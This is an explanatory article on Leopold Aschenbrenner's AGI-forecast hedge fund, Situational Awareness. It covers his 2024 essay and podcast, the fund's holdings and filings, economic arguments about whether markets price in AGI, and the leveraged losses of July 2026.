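# Investing on a forecast of AGI: Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund

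## The 2024 essay, the podcast and the founding of the fund

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco hedge fund that invests on the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can, will arrive within a few years. It reported a 439% gain for the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. It then lost about 67% in July and sold most of its holdings of publicly traded stocks to Citadel, a larger rival. After that loss it was still up around 80% for the year, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*.

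Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had never managed money before. He studied economics and mathematics-statistics at Columbia University, graduated as valedictorian in 2021 at age 19, and did economic research at Oxford. In 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The foundation collapsed with the exchange that November. Bankman-Fried had taken FTX customers' money, but no evidence has emerged that the foundation's staff knew. In 2023 Aschenbrenner moved to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people.

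OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked internal information. Two months later he gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, as people at OpenAI did all the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because he had already been warned for sending the board a memo on the company's weak protection against foreign theft. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed many of his other claims (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

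### The essay's forecast

Aschenbrenner (2024) released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, on 4 June 2024. In it, he predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) by the end of the decade. The opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, gives the calculation behind the 2027 date.

Aschenbrenner counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly three. Better algorithms had been adding about as much again, because each year's methods needed only about a third of the previous year's computing to reach the same performance. Together, the two raised what he called effective compute by about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10,000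 in the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner's own best guess was higher, at about five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold), within a range of three to six. He thought two more orders of magnitude of raw computing were "very likely" by the end of 2027, which would require a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought three were only plausible, which would require a cluster costing $100 billion or more. His central estimate for algorithms was another two, so reaching five in total would take either the $100 billion cluster or more algorithmic progress than he expected.

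He used past progress to estimate what this number meant for ability. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and in his comparison it had raised the models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another step of that size to raise them to the level of a PhD or an expert. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the orders of magnitude measure what goes into a model, while the school levels are an analogy that he himself called "difficult and flawed".

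Aschenbrenner also described a gain that does not fit on the scale. He called it "unhobbling", which meant removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using what it already knows, for example by letting it reason step by step before it answers or giving it tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that better later training and better surrounding software raised the score of the same underlying GPT-4 on a set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. In 2024 a model could think usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes of human work. He expected further unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that would learn how a company works, operate a computer and work alone on a project for weeks.

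Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would "be able to do the work of an AI researcher/engineer", which was also his working definition of AGI. Robotics might take longer, and law or regulation might slow adoption in medicine, but he expected the rest to follow quickly once AI could automate AI research. Near the end of the chapter he wrote more firmly that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", then conceded that the error bars were large. Laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". In an addendum, he wrote that growth in spending and hardware would have to slow after the early 2030s, so if this burst of scaling did not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off.

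Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that the case rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had packaged what was already common wisdom inside the laboratories. For an investor that is hardly a criticism, since Aschenbrenner's important claim was that stock prices did not yet reflect this wisdom. *Situational Awareness*, the short post announcing the series on his own website, begins with the sentence "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI."

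### What he told Dwarkesh Patel

The interview came out on the same day as the essay and ran for more than four hours. Much of it was about the physical infrastructure behind AI. Aschenbrenner described AI as an industrial process and outlined how the largest training cluster would grow from 100 megawatts and billions of dollars in 2024 to a gigawatt and tens of billions by 2026, then ten gigawatts and hundreds of billions by 2028. He expected a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030 that would use more than a fifth of US electricity production.

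Near the end of the podcast, Patel asked why anyone who expected AGI in a few years would start an investment firm. Aschenbrenner said it was partly because the decade after AGI would be wild and "capital will really matter". He also expected his own skills to lose their value, because being clever might count for little in four years. A friend had joked that the firm was a perfect hedge, because if AGI came, he would have turned his talent into capital in time, and if it didn't, he would still be young and smart.

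Aschenbrenner also estimated the possible profit: "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." A development is priced in when market prices already reflect it, so that it offers no extra profit when it happens. He was therefore describing what an investor might make if everyone else suddenly came to share his view, whether or not AGI had arrived. He didn't explain how he reached that number, and added that one could probably make far more by holding the right investments in the right order.

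Aschenbrenner also discussed the order in which AI investments would become attractive. Until then, he argued, Nvidia had been the only real way to bet on AI, because AI was a large part of its business. TSMC, the chipmaker, got only a couple of percent of its revenue from AI, so even several doublings of AI demand would barely raise its total revenue. As AI's share grew, TSMC would become worth owning, then makers of memory and suppliers of power, and at some point Google. Late in the sequence, he expected interest rates after inflation to climb, perhaps above 10%, because companies would borrow enormous sums to build and consumers who expected to be much richer would have less reason to save. Higher rates would push down share prices in general even as growth took off, and he thought the trade to make then would be a bet against bonds.

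Patel brought up the dot-com boom, when plenty of people were right about the internet and still lost money on the timing. "Not blowing up is task number one and two," Aschenbrenner replied. He said the fund had to be able to survive a few wrong calls, such as AI stalling for a year or revenue arriving late, and had to be very careful about its overall risk because unforeseen events would happen. Patel mentioned that Peter Thiel's hedge fund had been described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said he wanted to build the same thing, but acknowledged that Thiel's had blown up and that the bear case was that such a fund is "too theoretical". He wanted a firm independent enough to speak in public and advise "important actors", because he thought most of the people who saw AGI coming worked in the laboratories and could not speak freely.

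Patel also asked why analysts who could read the same graphs had not already bid the prices up. Aschenbrenner said he used to believe in efficient markets but now thought that some groups of smart people, notably in San Francisco, could see parts of the future before everyone else. His evidence was that a similar circle had seen the COVID pandemic coming and profited by betting that the market would fall. He added, "I might be wrong." This one case, picked after the fact, shows that markets can be slow to take in an exponential trend, but not that the same people would be right again.

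### Founding, backers and staff

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. It can take long positions, which gain when prices rise, and short positions, which gain when prices fall. It can also buy call options, which give it the right to buy a share at a set price by a set date, and put options, which give it the right to sell on the same terms. If it borrows, it has leverage, which is its total exposure divided by its own capital. At three times leverage, a 10% fall in prices costs the fund 30% of its capital. Outsiders see only some of these positions, through the 13F, a quarterly US filing in which large managers disclose their US-listed shares and some options. The filing omits short sales, most foreign holdings and private stakes.

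The fund has no single launch date. Aschenbrenner announced the firm in the June 2024 interview, when its first backers had already committed. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) puts the fund's launch in July. Situational Awareness gives September 2024 as its founding date on its website, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) billed Aschenbrenner as the firm's founder for a talk on 30 September. Situational Awareness' *Form 13F-HR* (2025), filed in February, shows that it owned shares on 31 December 2024.

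The early backers were the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. A blog post by the private bank Syz Group, *The 25-year-old who bet on AI's infrastructure*, puts the seed money at about $225 million. Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness surpasses $20 billion*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives a consistent figure of a "few hundred million dollars". It also lists the trading firm Jane Street among the investors by June 2026. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his own net worth in the fund. Many investors also agreed to lock up their money for years, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. A lock-up keeps investors from withdrawing in a bad month, but it doesn't bind banks that have lent the fund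 money.

Carl Shulman, who had forecast AI progress and studied its governance for years, became director of research. Aschenbrenner had thanked him in the essay. Unusually for that field, Shulman had also worked in finance, at Thiel's Clarium Capital. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor in hedge funds, put in his own money and became an adviser. At its peak in July 2026, the fund had $45 billion in assets but still had only eight employees, four of them on the investment side, according to The Decoder. By November it had about 30 employees, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

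People who want to bet on a new technology usually start a venture capital fund and buy stakes in young private companies. One investor told Goldman about asking Aschenbrenner why he had not. As the investor recalled, he answered that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets, where a fund can buy and sell large amounts quickly, were big enough to take full advantage of it. This reasoning follows from the essay, because if the bottleneck is chips and electricity, many of the companies that supply them are already publicly listed. But a listed share has a new price every day, and a lender can act on that price long before the forecast comes true or fails. By November 2026 the fund's remaining assets, more than $10 billion, were mostly private investments.

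### The forecast in December 2026

The forecast has held up well so far, with about a year left before its date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) comes close to measuring what Aschenbrenner meant by agents. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held to the end of 2027, the horizon would pass 300 hours, or about eight working weeks. This projection uses the same straight-line reasoning as the essay and has the same weakness, and a model that failed half the time would still be less reliable than most employers expect a colleague to be.

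AI research, the ability Aschenbrenner singled out, is now partly automated. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after Aschenbrenner's date. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

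His account of how this would happen has been less accurate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The essay estimated that GPT-4 used between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25, so those models used at most about twelve times as much. The essay's rate of half an order of magnitude a year would have meant about thirty times as much. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. These figures cover only one company, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but progress has depended less on ever larger training runs than the essay implied.

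Other forecasters have moved towards Aschenbrenner's date. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

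## How a forecast of AGI was turned into a portfolio

### What a forecast is worth to an investor

An investor makes extra money from a forecast only where it differs from the one already in the price. Suppose an asset will be worth 5 if AGI comes soon and 1 if it doesn't. If other investors give AGI a 10% chance, they will pay 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 for it. An investor who gives AGI a 50% chance values it at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If the 50% is right, buying at 1.4 more than doubles the investor's money on average. But if everyone gave AGI a 50% chance, the price would already be 3, and the correct forecast would earn nothing extra.

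By the buyer's own estimate, there is a 50% chance of ending up with 1, a loss of 29%. But if other investors raise their estimate from 10% to 50%, the price rises to 3 and the buyer can sell at a profit, whether or not AGI ever arrives. If they instead cut their estimate to 5% after a bad month, the price falls to 1.2, a 14% loss for a buyer whose forecast may still be right.

The example leaves out timing. A rise from 1.4 to 3 is a return of 46% a year if it takes two years but only 8% a year if it takes ten. Waiting can also be expensive. *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) describes the investors who bet against US subprime mortgages before the 2008 crash. They were right, but they paid for years to keep their positions open. Michael Burry, the best known of them, nearly had to exit the trade before it paid off because his own investors revolted.

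The example also assumes that the asset's owner collects the 5. AGI could make the world much richer but leave little for a particular company's shareholders, if competitors sell the same thing and push the price down to cost. If the asset would be worth only 1.5 with AGI, the same disagreement about the odds would give an expected profit of 19% instead of 114%. An investor therefore also needs to forecast which companies will be hard to replace.

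Finally, money has to be useful after AGI arrives. It would be useless if AGI killed everyone and would hardly matter if AGI made everything abundant. If the buyer expects one of these outcomes in half of the futures with AGI, the asset is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75 to them, and the expected profit falls to 25%. Aschenbrenner, however, told Patel that capital would matter a great deal in the decade after AGI.

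### Whether AGI is already priced in

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to infer the market's forecast of transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less reason to save. Less saving lets lenders charge more, so long-term real rates should rise whether investors expect AI to bring very fast growth or extinction.

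The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and a risk of extinction raises it. The term σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, which was close to actual rates in rich countries when they wrote. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. By the same formula, growth of 1% with an added 5% yearly risk of extinction would give about 7%.

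Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. These bonds are fairly new and the periods overlap, so the pattern rests on few independent cases. In the forum post that preceded the paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were radically underestimating it. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's dates for AGI has to choose the second explanation.

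*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors react to news about AI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If a release makes people expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule implies that government bond yields should rise. Yields instead fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

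Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple formula predicts. Taken literally, the model implies that an average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Either would be an odd effect for good news about AI progress to have.

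Economists have offered several reasons why faster growth from AI might not raise interest rates. One is that the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to fall behind and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with unequal households in which the safe rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents work by Kung, Lustig and Paron, who argue that AI growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about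 who controls the technology as well as how good it is.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes an older objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If growth brings new kinds of goods that people want as much as they wanted the old ones, extra income stays valuable and nobody has a reason to save less. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save as a precaution. The paper's formula subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2σ², so with σ at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower the rate by 2 points. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth did not show up in interest rates.

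Low interest rates are therefore only weak evidence that the market has missed AGI. Share prices mattered more to Situational Awareness, which mainly bought shares. Chow and colleagues consider share prices harder to interpret than interest rates, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. The fund relied on a narrower claim, that companies supplying AI would earn more than their share prices implied.

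### Reasons other than profit

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wanted to make money, protect himself against his skills losing value, and be free to speak in public. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, described the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change", a plan for how an action will influence the world. Douglas thought Aschenbrenner was using the fund to earn credibility in finance by betting his own money on his forecast. A large bet is better evidence than an essay that Aschenbrenner believes his forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

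People who give money to reduce risks from AI may have another reason to invest in AI, called mission hedging. This means holding assets that pay most when a cause most needs money. For instance, a climate charity could hold oil shares because it will have the most work to do if the oil industry thrives.

Mission hedging can make sense even for someone with no edge over the market. Suppose a donor agrees that AGI has a 10% chance of coming soon, but thinks money for safety does four times as much good if AGI does come soon. Keeping 1.4 in cash does an expected 1.4 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.82 units of good. Spending it on the asset from the earlier example does 0.1 × 5 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, nearly 60% more, although the expected profit is zero. This only works if the gains arrive while there is still time to spend them on safety, and the calculation changes if the investment itself speeds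 up AI. Aschenbrenner described a different hedge, for his own career.

### How to read the filings

The fund's 13F filings are the main public record of what it held, but they are easy to misread. *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), written by staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains the rules. A manager has 45 days after the end of a quarter to list what it held on the last day. The filing omits short positions, and the manager does not subtract them from its long ones. The filing does include many of the options a manager has bought, although Goldman wrote that 13Fs don't disclose derivatives. It leaves out options the manager has written (sold to someone else).

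The filing lists an option at the value of the underlying shares, not at what the fund paid for it. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a fund pays $4 for a put on it. The filing shows $100, although the fund can lose only $4. Its possible gain depends on the put's strike price and expiry date, which the filing omits. Adding puts to shares to get a "portfolio size" is even more misleading, because it counts bets on falling prices as money invested in rising ones.

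### From Intel and power to memory

The essay's forecast required clusters of chips that would use gigawatts of electricity. Factories and power plants take years to build, so their owners could charge more while demand exceeded supply, whichever laboratory built the best model. The fund expected these owners to keep the profits, and most of its known holdings follow from that view.

The fund's first filing listed only $255 million at the end of 2024, according to *From $255M to $13.7B in 6 Quarters* by BitcoinMiningStock, a sponsored trade blog. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model, and AI shares fell because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. The fund lost money at first, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Graham Duncan, the fund's adviser, told Goldman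 that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, thought the market had overreacted, and bought. He also said that after an analyst at a large technology fund said, "Leopold says it's fine," that fund reportedly kept its shares.

Buying was consistent with the essay, which had forecast steadily more efficient algorithms and therefore cheaper models. But Duncan had his own money in the fund, and its filing for March 2025 shows sales as well as purchases. MarketBeat's *Situational Awareness LP* records that the fund sold all its shares in the chip designer Marvell and in Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres. Together these had made up more than half the value of the holdings it listed in December. It added to its stake in the power producer Constellation Energy and bought shares in Core Scientific, Applied Digital and IREN.

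Core Scientific and IREN had mined bitcoin, which, like AI, takes large buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. Miners already had sites and power connections that an AI company might otherwise wait years to get, and they were converting their sites to run AI.

The largest entry in March 2025 was call options on $459 million of Intel shares, nearly half of the filing's total when options are counted at the value of the underlying shares. Intel's shares rose that summer after the US government invested in the company and Nvidia agreed to take a $5 billion stake. The essay had framed AI as a contest with China, so government support for an American chipmaker was not a complete surprise. But its calculation of AGI by 2027 gave no reason to buy Intel that spring. Some observers told Goldman that the fund's early results might owe more to timing than to skill.

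By the end of 2025, the holdings reported in the fund's filing had grown to $5.5 billion. HedgeTrace's *Situational Awareness LP* lists CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, as the largest at $1.2 billion, followed by the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy at $911 million and Intel at $747 million. All three figures include call options. Holdings in four companies that started in bitcoin mining or similar data centres totalled another $1.2 billion. Goldman (2026) concluded in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund was betting mainly on electricity and computing capacity rather than on developers such as Anthropic.

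That was a fair reading of the filing, but the filing didn't include one of the fund's biggest investments. In February 2025 the fund had bought a private stake in Anthropic when the company was valued at $61.5 billion. By June 2026 the stake was about 20% of the portfolio, according to Hedgeweek, and Brown later put its value at $5 billion. The stake protected the fund against one way the bottleneck argument could fail, with profits going to the developers instead of their suppliers. The fund had also bought shares in the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix in late 2024, which don't appear in the filings either.

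### The puts on chipmakers

The total in the fund's filing for March 2026 jumped to $13.7 billion, but $8.5 billion of that was the underlying value of puts. BitcoinMiningStock found that the fund's shares and calls had fallen from $5.5 billion to $5.2 billion, although some readers took the higher total as a sign that the fund had more than doubled its bet on AI. The largest puts were on a fund of semiconductor shares ($2 billion) and on Nvidia ($1.6 billion), with others on Oracle, Broadcom, AMD and ASML. The fund had also replaced its Intel calls with puts.

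The filing shows that the fund had bought the puts, because under the SEC's rules a manager does not report puts it has sold. BitcoinMiningStock had cautioned that the filing could not show whether they were bought or sold. Outsiders could not tell how much the fund had paid or how far prices had to fall before it gained. If the puts cost, for illustration, 5% of the underlying value, the whole $8.5 billion position would have cost $425 million.

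The filing also doesn't include the purpose of the puts. Hedgeweek described them as either a hedge or a bet that chip shares would fall. A hedge would have offset some of the losses on the fund's other AI shares if the whole sector fell. A bet against chip shares would fit what Aschenbrenner had told Patel, that Nvidia was the early way to invest in AI and that memory and power came later. The fund held roughly equal puts and calls on Micron and TSMC, a combination that pays off if the price moves far in either direction.

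The fund's bets against other industries are harder to trace. Goldman reported in 2025 that the fund was shorting industries that AI might leave behind, but did not name them. Software is an obvious candidate, since AI can now write much of it, but the filings show little about such bets. At the end of 2025, the fund held a put on $9 million of shares in Infosys, an Indian software-services company.

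### The portfolio in June 2026

By 30 June, Aschenbrenner no longer held the puts on Nvidia and the semiconductor fund, according to Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP*. His filing for that date listed 31 holdings worth $20.2 billion. The two largest were the memory makers SanDisk ($5.7 billion) and Micron ($5.6 billion), together 56% of the total. They made up only about a quarter of the fund's net assets, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness built major Micron and Sandisk positions before July tech rout*. The next largest were Bloom Energy, TSMC and the computing provider Nebius, at $1 billion to $2 billion each.

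The fund was looking for bottlenecks, and memory was one. AI chips sit idle unless memory can feed them data fast enough, and few companies make memory. Micron's gross margin reached 84.9%, meaning it kept about $85 of every $100 in sales after direct production costs, according to Richmond (2026) in *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled*. SanDisk's annual data-centre revenue grew more than fivefold, and it signed agreements with minimum revenue commitments of $93.9 billion.

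Share prices had caught up quickly, however. The December filing valued SanDisk at about $237 a share, and on 30 June it traded at about $2,274. Over those six months the fund's stake grew from $250 million to $5.7 billion, as its number of shares rose to 2.4 times the December level and the price to 9.6 times. The fund bought about 743,000 of those shares between April and June. An investor who had thought SanDisk undervalued at $237 needed a new reason to think so at several times that price. Perhaps the fund had one, since SanDisk's sales were growing fast, but the original forecast of AGI by 2027 was not enough.

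### Returns to June 2026

Goldman reported that Situational Awareness gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. Hedgeweek, citing people familiar with the fund, put its return for all of 2025 at roughly 200%, which implies that the fund about doubled in value in the second half. The same people said it rose about 270% in the first five months of 2026 and had gained more than 1,000% since launch. In a letter on 24 July, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026.

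If those figures are right, the fund gained about 46% in June. After the July losses, its gain for the year was down to 88.5% by the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

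## Borrowed money and the losses of July 2026

### How leverage forces a fund to sell

Situational Awareness had bought many of its shares with borrowed money, which is how a bad month for AI shares nearly destroyed it.

Suppose a fund has 100 of its own capital and borrows 200 to hold 300 in shares, giving it leverage of three. If prices fall 20%, the shares are worth 240 but the fund still owes 200, so its capital falls to 40 and its leverage rises to six. To get back to three, it has to sell shares worth 120, half of what it has left, and use the money to repay its lender. A hedge fund's prime broker, the bank that lends to it and holds its assets as security, can insist on this by making a margin call, a demand for more cash or security after those assets have fallen in value.

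Selling that much can push prices down again. If the remaining 120 of shares lose another 10%, the fund's capital drops from 40 to 28, its leverage climbs back to almost four, and it has to sell more. Even if prices return to their starting level right after the first sale, the remaining shares rise only from 120 to 150. The fund still owes 80, so it ends with capital of 70, while an investor who had borrowed nothing would be back at 100.

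Short positions are supposed to limit the losses from such a fall, but if the shorted shares rise while the shares the fund owns drop, the fund loses money on both.

### From the July letter to the sale

On Friday 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors to report the 439% gain. According to Brown, he added in a postscript that it seemed a good time to put in more money. He asked for it by 1 August, according to The Decoder. AI shares were already falling because investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI infrastructure would pay off.

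Over the whole month, the Nasdaq 100 fell about 10% and the main index of US-listed chip shares fell 25%, according to *24岁“AI先知”陨落，基金享年两岁* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅. Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and CoreWeave, all known investments of the fund, each fell more than 30%.

The fund's short positions added to its losses. It had shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, expecting AI to replace their products, but their shares rose by about as much as the AI shares fell (The Free Press, 2026). In his November letter, Aschenbrenner told investors that the software and IT-outsourcing stocks he had shorted had risen 30% to 50%, according to a Chinese-language summary (晓静, 2026). He had also shorted Micron to protect his holdings in two other memory makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. The fund's June filing had listed $5.6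 billion of long positions in Micron. Since filings omit short sales, outsiders cannot tell whether the fund already had both positions then or reversed its view in July.

Roytburg (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and shorted those shares, betting that it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet these margin calls, which pushed prices down further.

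By Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner was trying to sell his private investments too. That night he agreed to sell $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares to a group led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia, then pulled out on Thursday morning, according to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*. He had also been negotiating with the large hedge funds Citadel and Millennium until well past midnight. Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, had heard rumours that a big fund was in trouble and had assembled senior staff to study its positions before contacting Aschenbrenner, according to CTech's *25-year-old AI investor’s $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check*.

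Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio, about $16 billion of it, at a discount of more than 10%. Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders. AI shares jumped that day after strong results from Microsoft. Micron and SanDisk were among the shares that rose more than 15% to 20%, according to the columnist 未来图灵, in *25岁“AI股神”死于黎明前* (2026). If one of these shares was worth $100 and Citadel bought it for $90, it would have been worth at least $115 by the evening. Citadel's actual profit is harder to estimate because the package also included short positions and options.

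### Reconciling the figures

In a letter to investors on 30 July, Aschenbrenner put the month's loss at 67% and said the fund was still up 80% for the year, according to Sen and Saini (2026). These figures are consistent with the earlier gain of 439%, which turns $100 into $539. A 67% loss then leaves $178, a gain of 78%. CTech applied the 67% loss to the $16 billion public portfolio alone, but this calculation gives a gain close to 80% only if the whole fund lost 67%.

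The 80% gain applies to an investor who had been in the fund since January. Someone who joined at the end of May, after the fund had gained 270%, would have been down about 52% by the end of July, and someone who joined at the end of June would have lost the full 67%.

The dollar amounts are less certain. The fund had about $10 billion left after the sale. Given its 67% loss, it would have started July with about $30 billion, but published figures for its earlier size vary widely.

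| Size before the losses | Source | Left after a 67% loss |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion, at the peak in early July | Son | $15 billion |
| Nearly $40 billion, at the end of June | 晓静 | $13 billion |
| More than $20 billion, before the crisis | Hedgeweek | At least $6.6 billion |

The $45 billion may have included everything the fund owned, even what it had bought with loans. Aschenbrenner wrote in November that the fund's long positions had been about 1.6 times its capital, and 1.6 times $28 billion is $45 billion. The figure of $20 billion also fits if it dates from the end of May, because the fund's 46% gain in June would have raised it to about $29 billion. But Roytburg described the $45 billion as capital. If that is right, the fund should have had about $15 billion left, and the reports of $10 billion were too low.

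The loss was therefore between $20 billion and $30 billion. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, gives the higher figure and reports that Stephen Witt, who profiled Aschenbrenner for the New Yorker in November, called the loss the largest of its kind in hedge-fund history. The Free Press's estimate of $35 billion matches a fall from $45 billion to $10 billion, but that would be a loss of 78%, not 67%.

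Reports of the fund's leverage also conflict. Roytburg wrote that it was leveraged three to four times, "borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital", but borrowing that much would make its leverage four to five times, because the total invested includes the fund's own dollar.

Neither figure fits easily with a 67% loss if the fund had that much in AI shares at the start of July. At four times leverage, a 30% fall would have cost 120% of its capital. Aschenbrenner's figures fit better. He put the fund's long positions at about $160 and its short positions at $100 for every $100 of capital. If the shares it held fell 30% and the shares it had shorted rose 30%, the fund would lose $78 of that $100. It may have lost less because its private investments held their value and its Micron short made money.

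His figures can also explain the reports of four times leverage. If the long positions fell 15% and the short ones rose 15%, the fund's capital would drop from $100 to $61, while its long and short positions together would total $251. Its leverage would rise from 2.6 to 4.1 times its capital without any new borrowing to buy shares.

### How much leverage would have been too much

Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argued that the 439% gain should itself have been a warning. He used the Kelly criterion, the formula for the bet size that gives the highest long-run growth for a known edge and risk. For an investment whose price moves continuously, the growth rate above the return on cash is approximately:

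g = fm − f²s²/2

Here f is the leverage, m is the edge (the expected yearly return above cash) and s is the volatility (how widely returns vary). The first term grows in proportion to leverage, but the second, the reduction due to large swings, grows with the square of leverage. The best leverage is m/s².

Brown assumed, generously in his view, that a portfolio of AI shares had an edge of 40% a year and a volatility of 50%. The best leverage would then be 0.4/0.5² = 1.6. The table shows what the formula implies for $100 after a year, measured against holding cash.

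| Leverage | Yearly growth rate above cash | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24% | $127 | $138 |
| 1.6 | 32% | $138 | $190 |
| 3.2 | 0% | $100 | $360 |
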